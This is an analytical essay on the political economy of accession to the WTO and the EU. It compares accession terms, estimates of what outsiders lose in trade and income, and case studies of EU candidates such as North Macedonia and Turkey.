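The same trend appears within the WTO's first decade or so. Jones (2009), in *The political economy of WTO accession*, finds that as the number of completed accessions grew, applicants waited longer, made more commitments on rules and bound their tariffs at lower rates. Jones thinks members learned from bargaining over each accession what they could get from the next applicant.

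The formal procedure can't explain the change, because it is basically the same as the GATT's. One question in the CAREC slides is why people complain about the procedure now when nobody did under the GATT. Jones's explanation would account for the difference, but so would a simpler one, that countries with easy cases finish first and the difficult ones are left for last. Terms would then seem to get tougher even if members treated each type of applicant as they did before.

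The averages depend heavily on a few difficult cases. Russia, Kazakhstan and China together made 363 of the 1,018 commitments in the later group. The median, which is less sensitive to such cases, rose only from 26 before 2001 to 37 afterwards.

The former Soviet republics allow a fairer test. Apart from Russia, they could not have joined the GATT as independent states before 1991, so they did not choose to stay out.

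| Economy | Joined | Questions answered | Laws passed | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz Republic | 1998 | 952 | 155 | 29 |
| Latvia | 1999 | 396 | 77 | 22 |
| Estonia | 1999 | 490 | 77 | 24 |
| Georgia | 2000 | 512 | 53 | 29 |
| Lithuania | 2001 | 640 | 167 | 28 |
| Moldova | 2001 | 861 | 124 | 28 |
| Armenia | 2003 | 434 | 87 | 39 |
| Ukraine | 2008 | 3,810 | 385 | 64 |
| Russia | 2012 | 2,566 | 529 | 163 |
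| Tajikistan | 2013 | 1,296 | 137 | 40 |
| Kazakhstan | 2015 | 1,900 | 412 | 118 |

Every republic that joined in 2003 or later made more commitments than any that joined before. Three of the five later ones are the largest economies on the list, so market size explains part of this. But Armenia made ten more commitments than its neighbour Georgia, which joined three years earlier, and Tajikistan made eleven more than the Kyrgyz Republic. In the former Yugoslavia, Montenegro made 35 commitments in 2012, while the much larger Croatia made only 27 in 2000. North Macedonia is an exception, with just 24 in 2003. For small countries, joining later seems to have added about a third to the number of commitments.

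The number of commitments is a crude measure of how much a country conceded, because it counts a promise to publish customs fees the same as a safeguard aimed at one country's exports. Kazakhstan made 118 commitments and China made 82, but few people would say that Kazakhstan got the worse deal. Even the count is uncertain, since Qin found 143 binding paragraphs in China's working party report, while the WTO's database lists 82 commitments.

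Brotto and colleagues also count the questions members asked each applicant, on the theory that questions lead to reforms. Viet Nam, for example, changed its investment law while members were questioning its restrictions on foreign firms. Across entrants, the number of questions correlates with the number of commitments (0.69) and the number of laws passed (0.77). But the link is loose enough that Ukraine answered far more questions than Russia and made less than half as many commitments.

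### The exception for the poorest countries

In December 2002, WTO members adopted guidelines under which they should show restraint towards least-developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, and they added to these in 2012. The guidelines seem to have worked, at least in limiting the number of commitments. Nepal made 25 in 2004, Laos 26 in 2013 and Liberia 31 in 2016. The six such countries in the sample averaged 28, close to the average for all entrants before 2001, while the other countries that joined after 2000 averaged 61. The six include Cabo Verde, which left the category shortly before joining.

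No least-developed country joined the WTO under Article XII before the guidelines existed, so we can't compare terms before and after. Members might have asked less of these countries even without the guidelines, because their markets are worth little to exporters. Pelc attributes the leniency to norms, but for the very poorest countries, commercial indifference would lead to the same leniency.

Lenient terms did not mean faster accession. Nepal took 15 years to join and Laos 16, while Ecuador took three. Members also still asked about domestic policy. Comoros, a group of small islands off East Africa, had given a state company a monopoly on importing rice, and members asked about it round after round. The government was reluctant at first but ended the monopoly by presidential decree in June 2023. It also promised to replace its internal taxes with a value-added tax.

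Liberia and Afghanistan joined in 2016 and were still the latest entrants in the WTO's accessions report for 2020, republished by WITA (2021). The next to join were Comoros and Timor-Leste in 2024. All four are least-developed countries, as is Ethiopia, which is still negotiating. Least-developed countries don't face the ordinary terms, so the 2024 accessions can't show whether those terms are still getting harder. The last entrants before 2025 to face them were Kazakhstan and Seychelles, both in 2015.

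### Market value against political alignment

Pelc appears to disagree with Davis and Wilf about what drives accession. In Pelc's account, members' exporters set the terms, so even a friendly country should have to make large concessions if its market is rich. Davis and Wilf think members give up trade gains to help countries whose foreign policy they like, so a friendly country should have to concede less.

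The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The value of a country's market could determine how much it concedes, while politics determines how long it waits. Davis and Wilf's results are compatible with this, since the size of an economy had no clear effect on the length of its talks.

But Davis and Wilf also tested terms directly, using Allee and Scalera's data, and here the two accounts do conflict. Countries that voted more often with the United States made smaller tariff cuts, faced smaller working parties and accepted fewer commitments. These are simple correlations, however, and China and Russia both have huge markets and seldom vote with the United States, so their heavy terms support either account equally well.

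Countries are more informative when market value and friendship with the United States should have opposite effects on their commitments. Taiwan, which joined in 2002 as Chinese Taipei, depends on American support for its security but has a rich market, and it made 63 commitments. Saudi Arabia, another close partner of the United States, made 59. Oman is also friendly with the United States but has a much smaller market, and it made 26. Laos, a one-party communist state, also made 26, although it benefited from the guidelines for poor countries. In these four cases, market value predicts the number of commitments better than friendship does.

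Japan and South Korea were both promising markets, but during the Cold War the United States let them in on lenient terms. Davis and Wilf suggest that members offered such terms while they were competing with the Soviet Union for friends, and imposed more economic conditions once that rivalry ended. Pelc's entrants are all recent, so the two studies may each be right about a different period. However, Davis and Wilf find that voting and democracy affected how soon countries applied about as much after the Cold War as before. Politics may have continued to influence who applied, and when, after it stopped getting them easier terms.

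Democracy complicates both accounts. Davis and Wilf find that democracies join sooner, but Pelc finds that they also open their markets more overall, while resisting harder in key industries. Perhaps they already want freer trade in most sectors and so settle quickly, except where a powerful industry can punish the government at the next election.

### How the choice of when to apply distorts the results

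Almost a quarter of countries applied in the first year they could, and 45% within five years. The rest had reasons to wait, and those reasons may also have affected the terms they got. Davis and Wilf describe the WTO's applicants as "an extreme sample of laggard countries".

This bias probably exaggerates how much joining later added to a country's commitments. The average number of commitments doubled after 2000, but it rose by roughly a third in the few pairs of small, similar countries. If those pairs are representative, more than half of the apparent increase came from a change in which countries were applying, rather than from members treating applicants more harshly.

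Self-selection probably has the opposite effect on Davis and Wilf's results for the length of talks. A government on bad terms with the members may expect trouble and put off applying until it is unusually keen or well prepared. The data would then include mainly those unfriendly states most likely to finish quickly, which would make political distance seem to lengthen talks less than it does.

The direction of the bias in Pelc's study is unclear. Most rich countries with large markets joined the GATT early, so most of the large markets that joined late had been centrally planned economies. Some of the concessions that seem to result from having a large market may therefore result from having had a planned economy. Pelc controls for earlier protection, which accounts for high tariffs but not for state-owned firms or controlled prices. Neumayer's study is the least affected because it explains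 the choices of existing members, though it too can include only countries that applied.

Brotto and colleagues defend their use of accession dates by arguing that an applicant chooses when to start but not when to finish. Only 12 of the 34 entrants they checked had the same leader at the start and the finish, which makes it less likely that a single reforming government explains both the application and the outcome. But an applicant can still influence the finishing date by stalling, as Iran did with its memorandum, or by conceding more to finish sooner.

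Every study of accession terms has a further bias, because it can only cover countries that accepted their terms. In 1979 Mexico had almost finished negotiating its entry to the GATT when President José López Portillo broke off the talks to show independence from the United States. Mexico joined seven years later, and a dataset of entrants would include only the terms it accepted then, not those it had turned down. Eighteen of the 80 negotiating countries in Davis and Wilf's sample had not joined by 2014. If some of them stayed out because of especially harsh demands, the published terms understate what members ask for.

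## Estimates of what it costs to stay outside

The harsher the terms of entry, the more a government needs to know what it would lose by refusing them. For the WTO, economists have mostly studied this by comparing how much members and outsiders trade. Rose (2004), in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, used data on 175 countries over more than fifty years and found little evidence that members traded more.

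If Rose was right, countries lost almost no trade by staying out of the GATT, and we need another explanation for why countries queued to join.

### Who counts as a member

Rose used a gravity model, the standard tool for studying trade flows. It predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and then checks whether membership explains any of what is left over:

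log(trade) = a + b₁ log(GDP₁ × GDP₂) + b₂ log(distance) + b₃ (both are members) + b₄ (only one is a member) + other factors.

A membership coefficient b corresponds to a change in trade of e^b − 1, so a coefficient of 0.20 means about 22% more trade than between two outsiders.

In *Institutions in International Relations*, Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007) reproduced Rose's result with their own data on 161 countries from 1946 to 2004, then changed who counted as a participant. Rose had counted only formal members, but many other territories gave and received most-favoured-nation treatment under the GATT. Most were colonies that their rulers had brought in. Others were former colonies that stayed on as de facto members after independence, or countries such as Japan and Switzerland that had provisional status before full entry.

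When countries that took part without formal membership are counted as participants instead of outsiders, the GATT and WTO raised trade between two participants by about 43%. The increase was 41% when both were formal members and 56% when neither was.

A simple example shows how the old coding could hide this. Suppose two true outsiders trade 100, two formal members trade 141 and two informal participants trade 156. If three quarters of the pairs a researcher labels "non-members" are informal participants, that group trades 142 on average, about the same as formal members, so formal membership seems to have no effect. The same problem arises when researchers follow one country over time. A former colony that had applied the GATT since 1948 and signed it in 1965 would show no jump in trade in 1965, because the terms on which it traded with other participants didn't change that year.

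Formal members could also have fewer rights than their status implied. More than sixty countries used an opt-out that let them refuse GATT terms to a particular partner. When both sides opted out, trade between them was about 75% lower, although this was rare and usually coincided with a serious political dispute.

### What an outsider gains by joining

The 43% figure compares two participants with two outsiders. A government deciding whether to join faces a different choice, because its partners will be in the club whether or not it joins. Goldstein and colleagues found that a participant and an outsider also traded about 20% more than two outsiders. One reason may be that countries such as the United States had older treaties that obliged them to extend their GATT tariff cuts to some non-members.

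So a country that joins moves from the "one participates" group to the "both participate" group, and the gain is the difference between the two. The last column below gives this difference, calculated from the coefficients Goldstein and colleagues report for each period.

| Period | Both participate, compared with neither | One participates, compared with neither | Implied gain in trade with participants from joining |
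|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1949 | 136% | 16% | 103% |
| 1956–1961 | 62% | 21% | 34% |
| 1961–1967 | 39% | 16% | 20% |
| 1967–1979 | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| After 1994 | 11% | 2% | 8% |

On these numbers, outsiders lost much less trade with each partner over time. This fits poorly with the idea that pressure to join a club rises as it grows. An outsider in the 1990s had far more partners inside the club than one in 1949, but members already accounted for about 70% of world trade in 1948, so the growth in membership can't make up for the fall in the estimated effect from 103% to 8%. The last row is the least reliable. By then only some Middle Eastern, formerly communist and very small states were still outside, and Goldstein and colleagues call their estimate for the period "imprecise and questionable".

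Later researchers have not settled the dispute. In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. On average across these estimates, membership raised trade by 23% between two members and by 14% between a member and an outsider. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. Individual estimates vary enormously, and much of the variation comes from differences in method.

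Estimates depend most on whether they include sales within each country. Suppose a country joins, lowers its barriers to everyone, and buys more from all foreign suppliers and less from its own. Comparing only its foreign suppliers with one another would show no change. Estimates that leave out domestic sales tend to be lower. Using their preferred methods, Campos and colleagues estimate that trade among members increases by 38% to 54%.

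Larch, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership*, also include domestic sales and get much larger estimates. They find that membership raised trade among members by 139% and trade between members and non-members by 72%. By contrast, Esteve‑Pérez, Gil‑Pareja and Llorca‑Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, apply modern methods to a large dataset and conclude that "Rose was right".

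The balance of the evidence now favours a real effect on trade. But in most of these estimates outsiders benefit too, so the headline figures for members overstate what a country loses by staying out. Even on the large estimates from Larch and colleagues, joining would raise an outsider's trade with members by about 39% (2.39/1.72), rather than 139%.

### Losses in income

Trade is only a means to higher income, and two groups of economists have simulated what each country's real income would have been if the GATT and WTO had never existed. For outsiders, this provides the comparison Gruber's argument depends on, between how they fare when the club exists and how they would fare if it didn't.

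*On the Heterogeneous Trade and Welfare Effects of GATT/WTO Membership* (Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues, 2022) covers manufacturing trade among 186 countries between 1980 and 2016. Members gained 3.95% on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 4.24% to a gain of 31.73%. Non-members lost 0.45% on average. In the earlier bargaining example, the founders cut the outsider's income from 100 to 70, whereas the average non-member here falls only to 99.55. The WTO made its members richer on average and left non-members only slightly poorer, which fits the older theories of mutual gain better than it fits Gruber's.

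Some outsiders may have lost much more than the average. Chang and Jin (2017), in *The GATT/WTO Welfare Effects*, covered up to 180 countries from 1950 to 2015 and found that outsiders gained slightly in the early decades, when they could benefit from members' tariff cuts without cutting their own tariffs. After 1980 they began to lose, and the losses grew. Yemen's losses peaked at more than 10% of real income. Belarus lost as much as 25% in 2012, but that year was unusual because the country had just been through a currency crisis.

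This trend is the opposite of the one in the table, and it's what we would expect if exclusion does more harm as a club expands. Part of the disagreement comes from how members treated outsiders. Chang and Jin estimate that rich members imported more from non-members, while developing members tended to raise their barriers against poor non-members, especially in recent years. The size of the losses also depends on the economic model, with larger effects when new firms can enter a market in response to trade than when the number of firms is fixed. I therefore trust the direction of these results more than the 25% figure.

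Chang and Jin also ran the simulation without preferential trade agreements, and outsiders lost more. A country with its own trade deals loses less by staying out, so it has less reason to accept the WTO's terms.

Estimates of China's losses from staying outside vary widely. In Davis and Wilf's illustration, which extrapolates from coefficients estimated by Goldstein and colleagues, joining in 1989 more than doubles China's trade by 2001. The illustration treats China as an average participant and, more importantly, assumes that the yearly gains would have built up. A single rise of 43% would not have doubled trade. To do that over twelve years, membership would have had to add about 6% a year to the growth China actually had. It is hard to see where so much extra growth would have come from, since most of China's partners already gave it most-favoured-nation tariffs. Chang and Jin find only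 small losses of income for China between 1980 and 2000, followed by gains of up to 8% after it joined. The doubling is therefore best read as an upper limit.

### Whether hard terms cause the gains

Countries that went through difficult accessions seem to have gained the most. Allee and Scalera divide members into those that joined early, those that joined automatically and those that went through a rigorous process. Using data from 1950 to 2006, they find that trade rose most in countries that had to liberalise most, especially in the first years after entry, and that countries which did little to join gained nothing.

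The second half of this finding is weaker than it looks. Many of the countries that joined automatically were former colonies that already had GATT treatment before they signed. As with the colony that signed in 1965, we wouldn't expect their trade to jump when they formally joined, even if the GATT had helped them a great deal. The difference between easy and hard accessions therefore partly reflects whether joining changed a country's situation.

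Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, look at economic growth instead, comparing developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with those that did not, before and after entry. By the year before accession, the joiners' growth rate had risen by about 2.4 percentage points relative to the others', and it stayed high for the next four years. The whole effect came from countries that had gone through rigorous negotiations. Even a temporary rise in growth leaves an economy permanently larger. According to Brotto and colleagues, the economies of the joiners in this study that made commitments ended up about 20% larger.

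*WTO accession and growth* (Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini, 2021) extended the analysis to 32 newly acceded countries and found an even bigger effect, with economies 30% larger five years after accession. Brotto and colleagues (2024) estimate that the negotiations alone added 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Countries whose talks were longer than the median gained 2.1 points, while those with shorter talks gained 0.5.

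The terms may have caused this growth, but there is a serious possibility that members imposed the hardest terms on countries that were about to grow anyway. Economies that joined the WTO through negotiation had been shrinking by about 2% a year in the five years before they applied, and grew by about 3% a year in the five years after. Many were former communist countries whose economies collapsed around 1990 and would probably have recovered to some extent without the WTO. They also had a lot to reform, and so a lot to gain from even the obvious reforms. Growth was already unusually high five years before accession. Brotto and colleagues attribute this to early reforms, but a recovery would produce the same pattern.

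The best of Tang and Wei's several replies uses the gap between applying and joining, which often lasts for years. If applying merely revealed that a government was reforming, growth should rise after application but not again at entry. They find a temporary rise after application and a separate one around accession. They also find larger benefits in countries with weak governance, where a promise to foreigners would add most to the government's credibility. In a placebo test, Brotto and colleagues assign countries the negotiating record of a randomly chosen member, and the effect disappears.

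These tests make it unlikely that the whole effect is an accident of timing. But I doubt they remove all of the post-communist recovery from the estimate, and 30% is too large to take at face value. None of the studies separates useful reforms from concessions that only benefit incumbents. A country may grow because members made it end a state monopoly, but it is unlikely to grow because they reserved the right to restrict its exports.

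The distinction also changes the cost of staying out. A government can abolish a monopoly or cut its own tariffs without joining. If most of the growth comes from reforms like these, an outsider gives up only secure access to foreign markets and a promise that later governments would find hard to break, neither of which it could get alone.

### Whether trade agreements are contagious

The domino theory predicts that exporters shut out of a new trade agreement will push their own government to seek one. Baldwin and Jaimovich (2012) tested this in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?* For each pair of countries, they measured how much the first country's agreements with third countries threatened the second's exports. The threat is greater when the first country is an important market for the second and has signed agreements with the second's important competitors. They found that the greater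 the threat, the more likely the pair were to sign an agreement, after allowing for other reasons they might want one.

That is better evidence than a wave of agreements alone, because it links each signature to a specific commercial threat. A wave could come from fashion or from a shared event such as the end of the Cold War. But the evidence still concerns agreements that the two sides usually negotiate together. Joining an existing club on its terms is a harder decision, and exporters' fears may not be enough to persuade a government to do it.

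As the European Community completed its single market in the early 1990s, the pressure to join was strong enough that the governments of Austria, Sweden, Finland, Norway and Switzerland all applied for membership within about three years. The first three joined in 1995, but voters in Norway and Switzerland stopped the process.

### Norway, Switzerland and Britain

Norwegians rejected EU membership for a second time in November 1994, by 52.2% to 47.8%. Norway already belonged to the European Economic Area, which gives it access to the single market in return for adopting single-market law. Norwegian officials can contribute while the Commission is drafting a law, but Norway has no vote when the EU adopts it. An official Norwegian review estimated in 2012 that the country had taken on about three quarters of EU law. Norway also pays grants to poorer EU members.

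Norway can refuse a new EU law, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the European Economic Area agreement. In 2011 Norway's government said it would reject a directive opening up postal services to competition. A new government dropped the objection two years later.

Norway chose its arrangement rather than being forced into a worse form of membership. It stayed out of the common fisheries and farm policies, and fishing was the issue on which it had most to lose in 1972. Norwegians gave up a vote over many rules they could accept and kept control of the few they cared about most, a trade that a country mainly concerned with influence over the rules would not have made.

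After its voters narrowly rejected the European Economic Area in December 1992, Switzerland sought better terms by negotiating separate agreements with the EU, field by field. This lasted until the EU became dissatisfied with the arrangement. When Switzerland walked away from talks on a common legal framework in May 2021, the EU declined to update an agreement on medical devices and kept Switzerland out of full participation in its main research programme. In December 2024 negotiators finished a new package under which Switzerland would adopt new EU law in the fields the agreements cover. Switzerland had a good alternative to joining, but it depended partly on what the EU would keep offering.

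In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Bloom and colleagues estimate that by 2025 the decision to leave the EU had reduced Britain's national income by 6% to 8%. They compared Britain with similar economies, and British firms heavily exposed to the EU with those that were not. Brotto and colleagues cite Grassi's estimate that joining the EU in 2004 had raised the new members' income per head by 32% by 2019. Grassi compared each country with a weighted mix of non-members that had followed a similar path before 2004.

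The cost of leaving differs from the cost of never joining. British firms had spent more than forty years building supply chains around membership, and after the 2016 referendum they faced years of uncertainty about what would replace it. A country that had never joined would have had neither problem. But Britain kept tariff-free trade in most goods, so its loss understates the cost of total exclusion. The gap between 6–8% and 32% also makes sense if poorer countries gain from the reforms and money that come with membership, which Britain didn't need.

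A loss of this size is painful but bearable for a rich country, and Britain has not applied to rejoin. It has begun to move towards Norway's position in some areas. In May 2025, Britain and the EU agreed to work towards a deal on food and plant health under which Britain would follow EU rules as they change and could comment on them but not vote.

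## Case studies of how EU candidates comply or refuse

Joining the EU was worth far more to the poorer countries of Eastern Europe than to Norway or Britain, but some of their governments still refused to do what the EU asked. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier explain why with their *external incentives model* in *Governance by conditionality* (2004), which draws on case studies of many countries and policy areas. In this model, the EU offers a reward on certain conditions. The candidate's government weighs the reward against the downsides of meeting them, and if it refuses, the EU usually just withholds the reward.

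Governments might also adopt EU rules for reasons other than gaining membership, either because European officials persuade them that the rules are right or because they copy policies that work elsewhere. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, recall that both reasons mattered mostly where membership did not depend on the rules. Before the EU offered membership, Eastern European governments adopted its rules only selectively.

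### How the parts of the model combine

Clear conditions make compliance more likely, because a government that doesn't know what will be enough tends to delay or take the wrong measures. A larger or earlier reward also helps. The government must believe that it will get in if it complies and won't otherwise. It weighs all this against what it could lose at home, such as votes, coalition partners or the support of groups that can block a reform.

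The EU has difficulty making its promise of membership and its threat of exclusion credible at the same time. It can easily do without a small candidate, which makes the threat believable but the promise doubtful. As talks proceed and the EU invests in preparing the candidate, the promise becomes more believable and the threat less so.

The model is verbal, but a simple inequality captures most of it. A government complies if

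(p − q) × R / (1 + r)^t > C,

where R is the value of membership to the government, p is its chance of getting in if it complies, q is its chance of getting in anyway, t is the wait in years, r is the rate at which it discounts the future, and C is the domestic cost. Suppose R is 100 and r is 10%.

| Situation | p | q | Wait | Expected gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible offer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 years | 50 | 30 | Complies |
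| Distant reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 15 years | 19 | 30 | Refuses |
| Doubtful promise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 years | 25 | 30 | Refuses |
| Doubtful threat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 years | 25 | 30 | Refuses |
| Compliance would cost the party its power | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 years | 50 | 120 | Refuses |

In the last row, even certain and immediate membership would bring only 100, so the EU can't solve the problem by making its promise more credible. Some governments stay in power by controlling broadcasters, harassing opponents or choosing compliant judges, and the EU's democratic conditions forbid all of these. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *European Neighborhood Policy*, finds that governments refused whenever compliance would have meant a change of regime and threatened their hold on power. The ruling party also bears the losses from complying, even though the reward goes largely to the country. If it loses office, its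 rivals will sign the accession treaty and take the credit.

Ordinary EU law seldom threatens a government in this way, since rules on matters such as food labelling rarely decide elections. *The External Incentives Model Embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2024) applies the model to five former Soviet republics and similarly distinguishes the costs of domestic transformation from those of regulation.

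### Slovakia, Latvia and the coding of cases

In *Costs, Commitment and Compliance*, Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel (2003) studied the EU's demands on democracy and human rights in Slovakia, Latvia and Turkey. They chose these as hard cases, where governments had reasons to resist. They would have learned little about the EU's influence from a country already becoming a liberal democracy.

Vladimír Mečiar governed Slovakia for most of 1992 to 1998. His government harassed the opposition and tightly controlled state television. The EU made Slovakia the same offer of membership as its neighbours, but Mečiar changed little, and in 1997 a negative assessment by the European Commission left the country out of the first group to start accession talks. His opponents took office after the 1998 election and met the conditions quickly enough for Slovakia to join with that group in 2004.

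Latvia had denied automatic citizenship to most of the Russian speakers who had settled there in Soviet times, and nationalist parties saw easier naturalisation as a danger to the state. Parliament still relaxed the law in 1998, and voters upheld the change in a referendum. The EU's demand for this change was unpopular, but it didn't require the government to give up its means of staying in power. Schimmelfennig and colleagues conclude that the EU's demands work through bargaining over material rewards, and that success depends on how much political harm complying would do to the candidate's government.

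Schimmelfennig (2004), in *The International Promotion of Political Norms in Eastern Europe*, made the comparison more systematic with qualitative comparative analysis. In this method, the researcher records whether each case meets each condition and whether the government complied, then looks for combinations of conditions that always accompany compliance. Slovakia after 1998 would count as a case where the offer was credible and complying would do the government little political harm, and it complied. Under Mečiar, Slovakia had the offer but did not comply, and complying would have done the government serious political harm.

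A credible prospect of joining the EU or NATO, combined with low political costs, was sufficient for compliance. It made no difference whether people in the country saw the demands as legitimate or whether the demands fitted its existing norms. Late in accession talks, however, governments that identified with the West complied even if this threatened their survival. This is hard to reconcile with Schimmelfennig's statement a year later that a credible offer and low costs are each necessary, since identification with the West may sometimes make up for high costs.

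This kind of coding also loses information. A government that thinks it has a 60% chance of membership may get the same "yes" as one that is almost certain, although the difference could determine whether a government complies.

An offer that a government refuses may still have an effect through elections. Vachudova argues that exclusion by the EU showed voters that their own government was the obstacle, and helped a divided opposition to unite. Schimmelfennig is more sceptical, because voters in these countries seem to have cared more about the economy and corruption, and later voted out reformers too. In this account, other issues decided the elections, but the results gave the EU's offer a chance to work. Once reformers had brought a country closer to membership, their opponents didn't want to lose what it had gained. The Croatian nationalists who lost power in 2000 returned in 2003 and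 continued with accession.

The EU had much less effect on neighbours to which it did not offer membership. On Freedom House's scale, where 1 is most free and 7 least free, Belarus went from 3.5 in the early 1990s to 6 in 2004, and Russia from 3.5 to 5.5, although EU policy linked closer relations to democracy there too. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries between 1988 and 2004 and found strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership in return for reform. But the countries the EU considered admitting may have been more likely to become democracies anyway than those it never considered, such as Algeria and Egypt.

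### North Macedonia

When Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reassessed the model in 2017, they found that candidates in the Western Balkans were offered the same reward as earlier candidates, but the promise was less believable and complying was harder domestically. In an EU survey in late 2015, 51% of respondents opposed further enlargement. Individual members were also using their vetoes in disputes that had little to do with the membership criteria.

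The country then called Macedonia applied in 2004, became a candidate in 2005 and adopted EU law energetically. The Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but from 2009 Greece blocked them because it objected to the country's name, which is also the name of a Greek region. Reform slowed from 2010, apart from a short burst in 2012 and 2013 when a solution to the name dispute seemed close. Meanwhile, Nikola Gruevski's government increased its control over the state, as a wiretapping scandal revealed in 2015.

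In June 2018 a new government under Zoran Zaev signed the Prespa agreement with Greece, promising to rename the country North Macedonia. Renaming the country was politically difficult at home. In a referendum that September, more than 90% of voters approved, but turnout was only about 37%. Parliament changed the constitution in January 2019 with the help of a few opposition members. Greece then stopped blocking the country, which joined NATO in 2020.

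The EU was slower to deliver. In October 2019 France blocked the opening of talks because it wanted to reform the accession procedure first. Members agreed to open them in March 2020, but in November Bulgaria vetoed the next step over a dispute about history and language. The talks formally began in July 2022 under a compromise, but North Macedonia can't open its first cluster of chapters until it adds Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. The constitution already names Bosniaks, Serbs and Albanians (Slobodna Bosna, *U USTAVU IMAJU BOŠNJAKE, SRBE I ALBANCE, ALI TO NIJE DOVOLJNO*, 2026). About 3,500 people declared themselves Bulgarian in the 2021 census.

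The party that most opposed the amendment won the 2024 election, and its leader, Hristijan Mickoski, became prime minister. In November 2026 the Commission reported that North Macedonia had not tried to adopt the amendment, according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Progress Report* (2026). SkopjeDiem's *PM Mickoski and EU Ambassador Rokas Address 2026 EC Progress Report* (2026) reports that Mickoski said at a press conference that his position had not changed and that enlargement should depend on results rather than bilateral disputes.

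His own condition, however, is that all 27 members accept a plan for minority rights before the amendment process begins, according to Republika English's *The importance of the minority rights action plan* (2026). In June he said 26 had unofficially done so, as MKD.MK's *Акцискиот план за правата на малцинствата е пречка само за Бугарија* (2026) reported. By the start of December Bulgaria had replied to the plan and talks were continuing, according to 24 ore's *Siljanovska-Davkova*.

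The external incentives model explains this fairly well. Renaming the country was probably a harder demand than adding one people to a list, but in 2018 the government could believe that only Greece stood in its way. Since then, two more members have blocked the country, and a government that amends the constitution for Bulgaria has good reason to expect another demand. Mickoski insists that Bulgaria consent to the plan, apparently to get some assurance before the constitution is amended.

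But the political difficulty of complying has changed along with the EU's credibility. Mickoski's party also opposed the new name, and its voters would probably punish it for giving way to Bulgaria. He told an EU forum in Brussels that the amendment touches on identity, according to Anadolu's *Mickoski*. Even Zaev's party, which supported the amendment before 2024, could not find the two-thirds majority needed to pass it. North Macedonia might therefore have refused even if it had fully trusted the EU.

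Easier reforms have continued. The EU's ambassador called the 2026 report better than the previous one and mentioned progress in digital policy, research and education, according to Republika English's *EU report finds that Macedonia made progress, is a front runner* (2026). North Macedonia already takes part in the common system for euro payments and expects to join the EU's roaming area, which would let its citizens use their phones in the EU at domestic rates. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find that small, near-term rewards like these produce compliance. These rewards may also weaken the pressure to amend the constitution, because the country is getting them without doing so.

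### Turkey

The EU recognised Turkey as a candidate in December 1999. Over the next five years Turkey abolished the death penalty, allowed some broadcasting in Kurdish and reduced the military's formal role in politics. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, the AKP, won the November 2002 election and sped up the reforms. Accession talks opened in October 2005.

By then, the promise was becoming less believable. The negotiating framework called the talks "open-ended" and allowed for permanent exceptions to full membership. Austria and France said they would hold referendums on Turkey's accession. In EU surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55% to 59% of respondents opposed Turkish membership even if Turkey met the conditions. Cyprus had joined in 2004 while still divided, and when Turkey refused to extend its customs union to the island, the EU froze part of the talks. By 2017 around half of the chapters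 were frozen, mostly because of vetoes by Cyprus and France.

After 2005 Turkey adopted EU rules only in areas that suited its government, and from about 2010 it gradually moved away from them. After a failed coup in 2016, the government imposed a state of emergency and arrested tens of thousands of people. In June 2018 EU ministers declared that accession talks had effectively come to a standstill. In March 2025 a Turkish court jailed Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, Erdoğan's strongest rival. Turkey is still formally a candidate in 2026, but its government could now easily lose power if it complied fully, so a more believable promise of membership might no longer be enough to persuade it.

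Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard Turkey as the clearest case of the EU losing influence as its promise of membership lost credibility. The political scientist Saatcioglu disagrees. She argues that the EU never made the ruling AKP a credible promise, and that the party reformed for domestic reasons. It wanted to please voters who favoured membership and religious supporters who hoped for more religious freedom. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also accept that the party had a strong interest in restraining the secular establishment. If that was its main aim, it may have stopped reforming because it had achieved it.

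The timing fits both explanations, since the promise weakened and the AKP became more secure during the same years. Earlier reforms help to distinguish between them. In August 2002, three months before the AKP's victory, the governing coalition, which had quite different supporters, abolished the death penalty in peacetime and legalised Kurdish broadcasting. This suggests that candidate status had some influence of its own, though it doesn't show how much of the AKP's later programme depended on it.

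### Hungary and Poland as members

Compliance with ordinary EU law did not get worse after countries joined, although the model predicts that it would, because the EU can no longer withhold membership and has only weaker penalties. The Commission issues a reasoned opinion to formally warn a member that it is breaking EU law. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compared how many of these each country received between 2008 and 2015, and found that most new members had better records than most old ones, with Poland as the main exception.

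Studies of how members apply EU directives in practice, beyond passing the required laws, have not found that new members are generally worse at it. One possible reason for their good record is that some prepared for entry by building specialised offices to carry out EU law. The countries with better offices of this kind also complied better afterwards.

The record on democracy was much worse in a few countries. *The EU's political conditionality and post-accession tendencies* (2008) found mixed results in Slovakia and Latvia in the first three years after accession, with some further progress. Hungary's government from 2010 and Poland's from 2015 concentrated power and weakened their opponents' ability to compete. The model doesn't explain well why this happened, but it does explain why the EU failed to reverse it. The other members could suspend Hungary's or Poland's votes only by unanimity,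 and both governments depended on these practices to hold power. Because of that failure, members now want stronger penalties for newcomers.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier summarise the pattern in a table of pluses and minuses, which looks like this in words:

| Setting | Reward or penalty | Credibility | Domestic cost | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe before entry | Very large | High | Moderate | Good |
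| Eastern Europe after entry, ordinary EU law | Small | High | Low | Good |
| Eastern Europe after entry, democracy | Large | Low, because the threat is weak | High | Poor |
| Western Balkans and Turkey before entry | Very large | Low, because the promise is weak | High | Poor |

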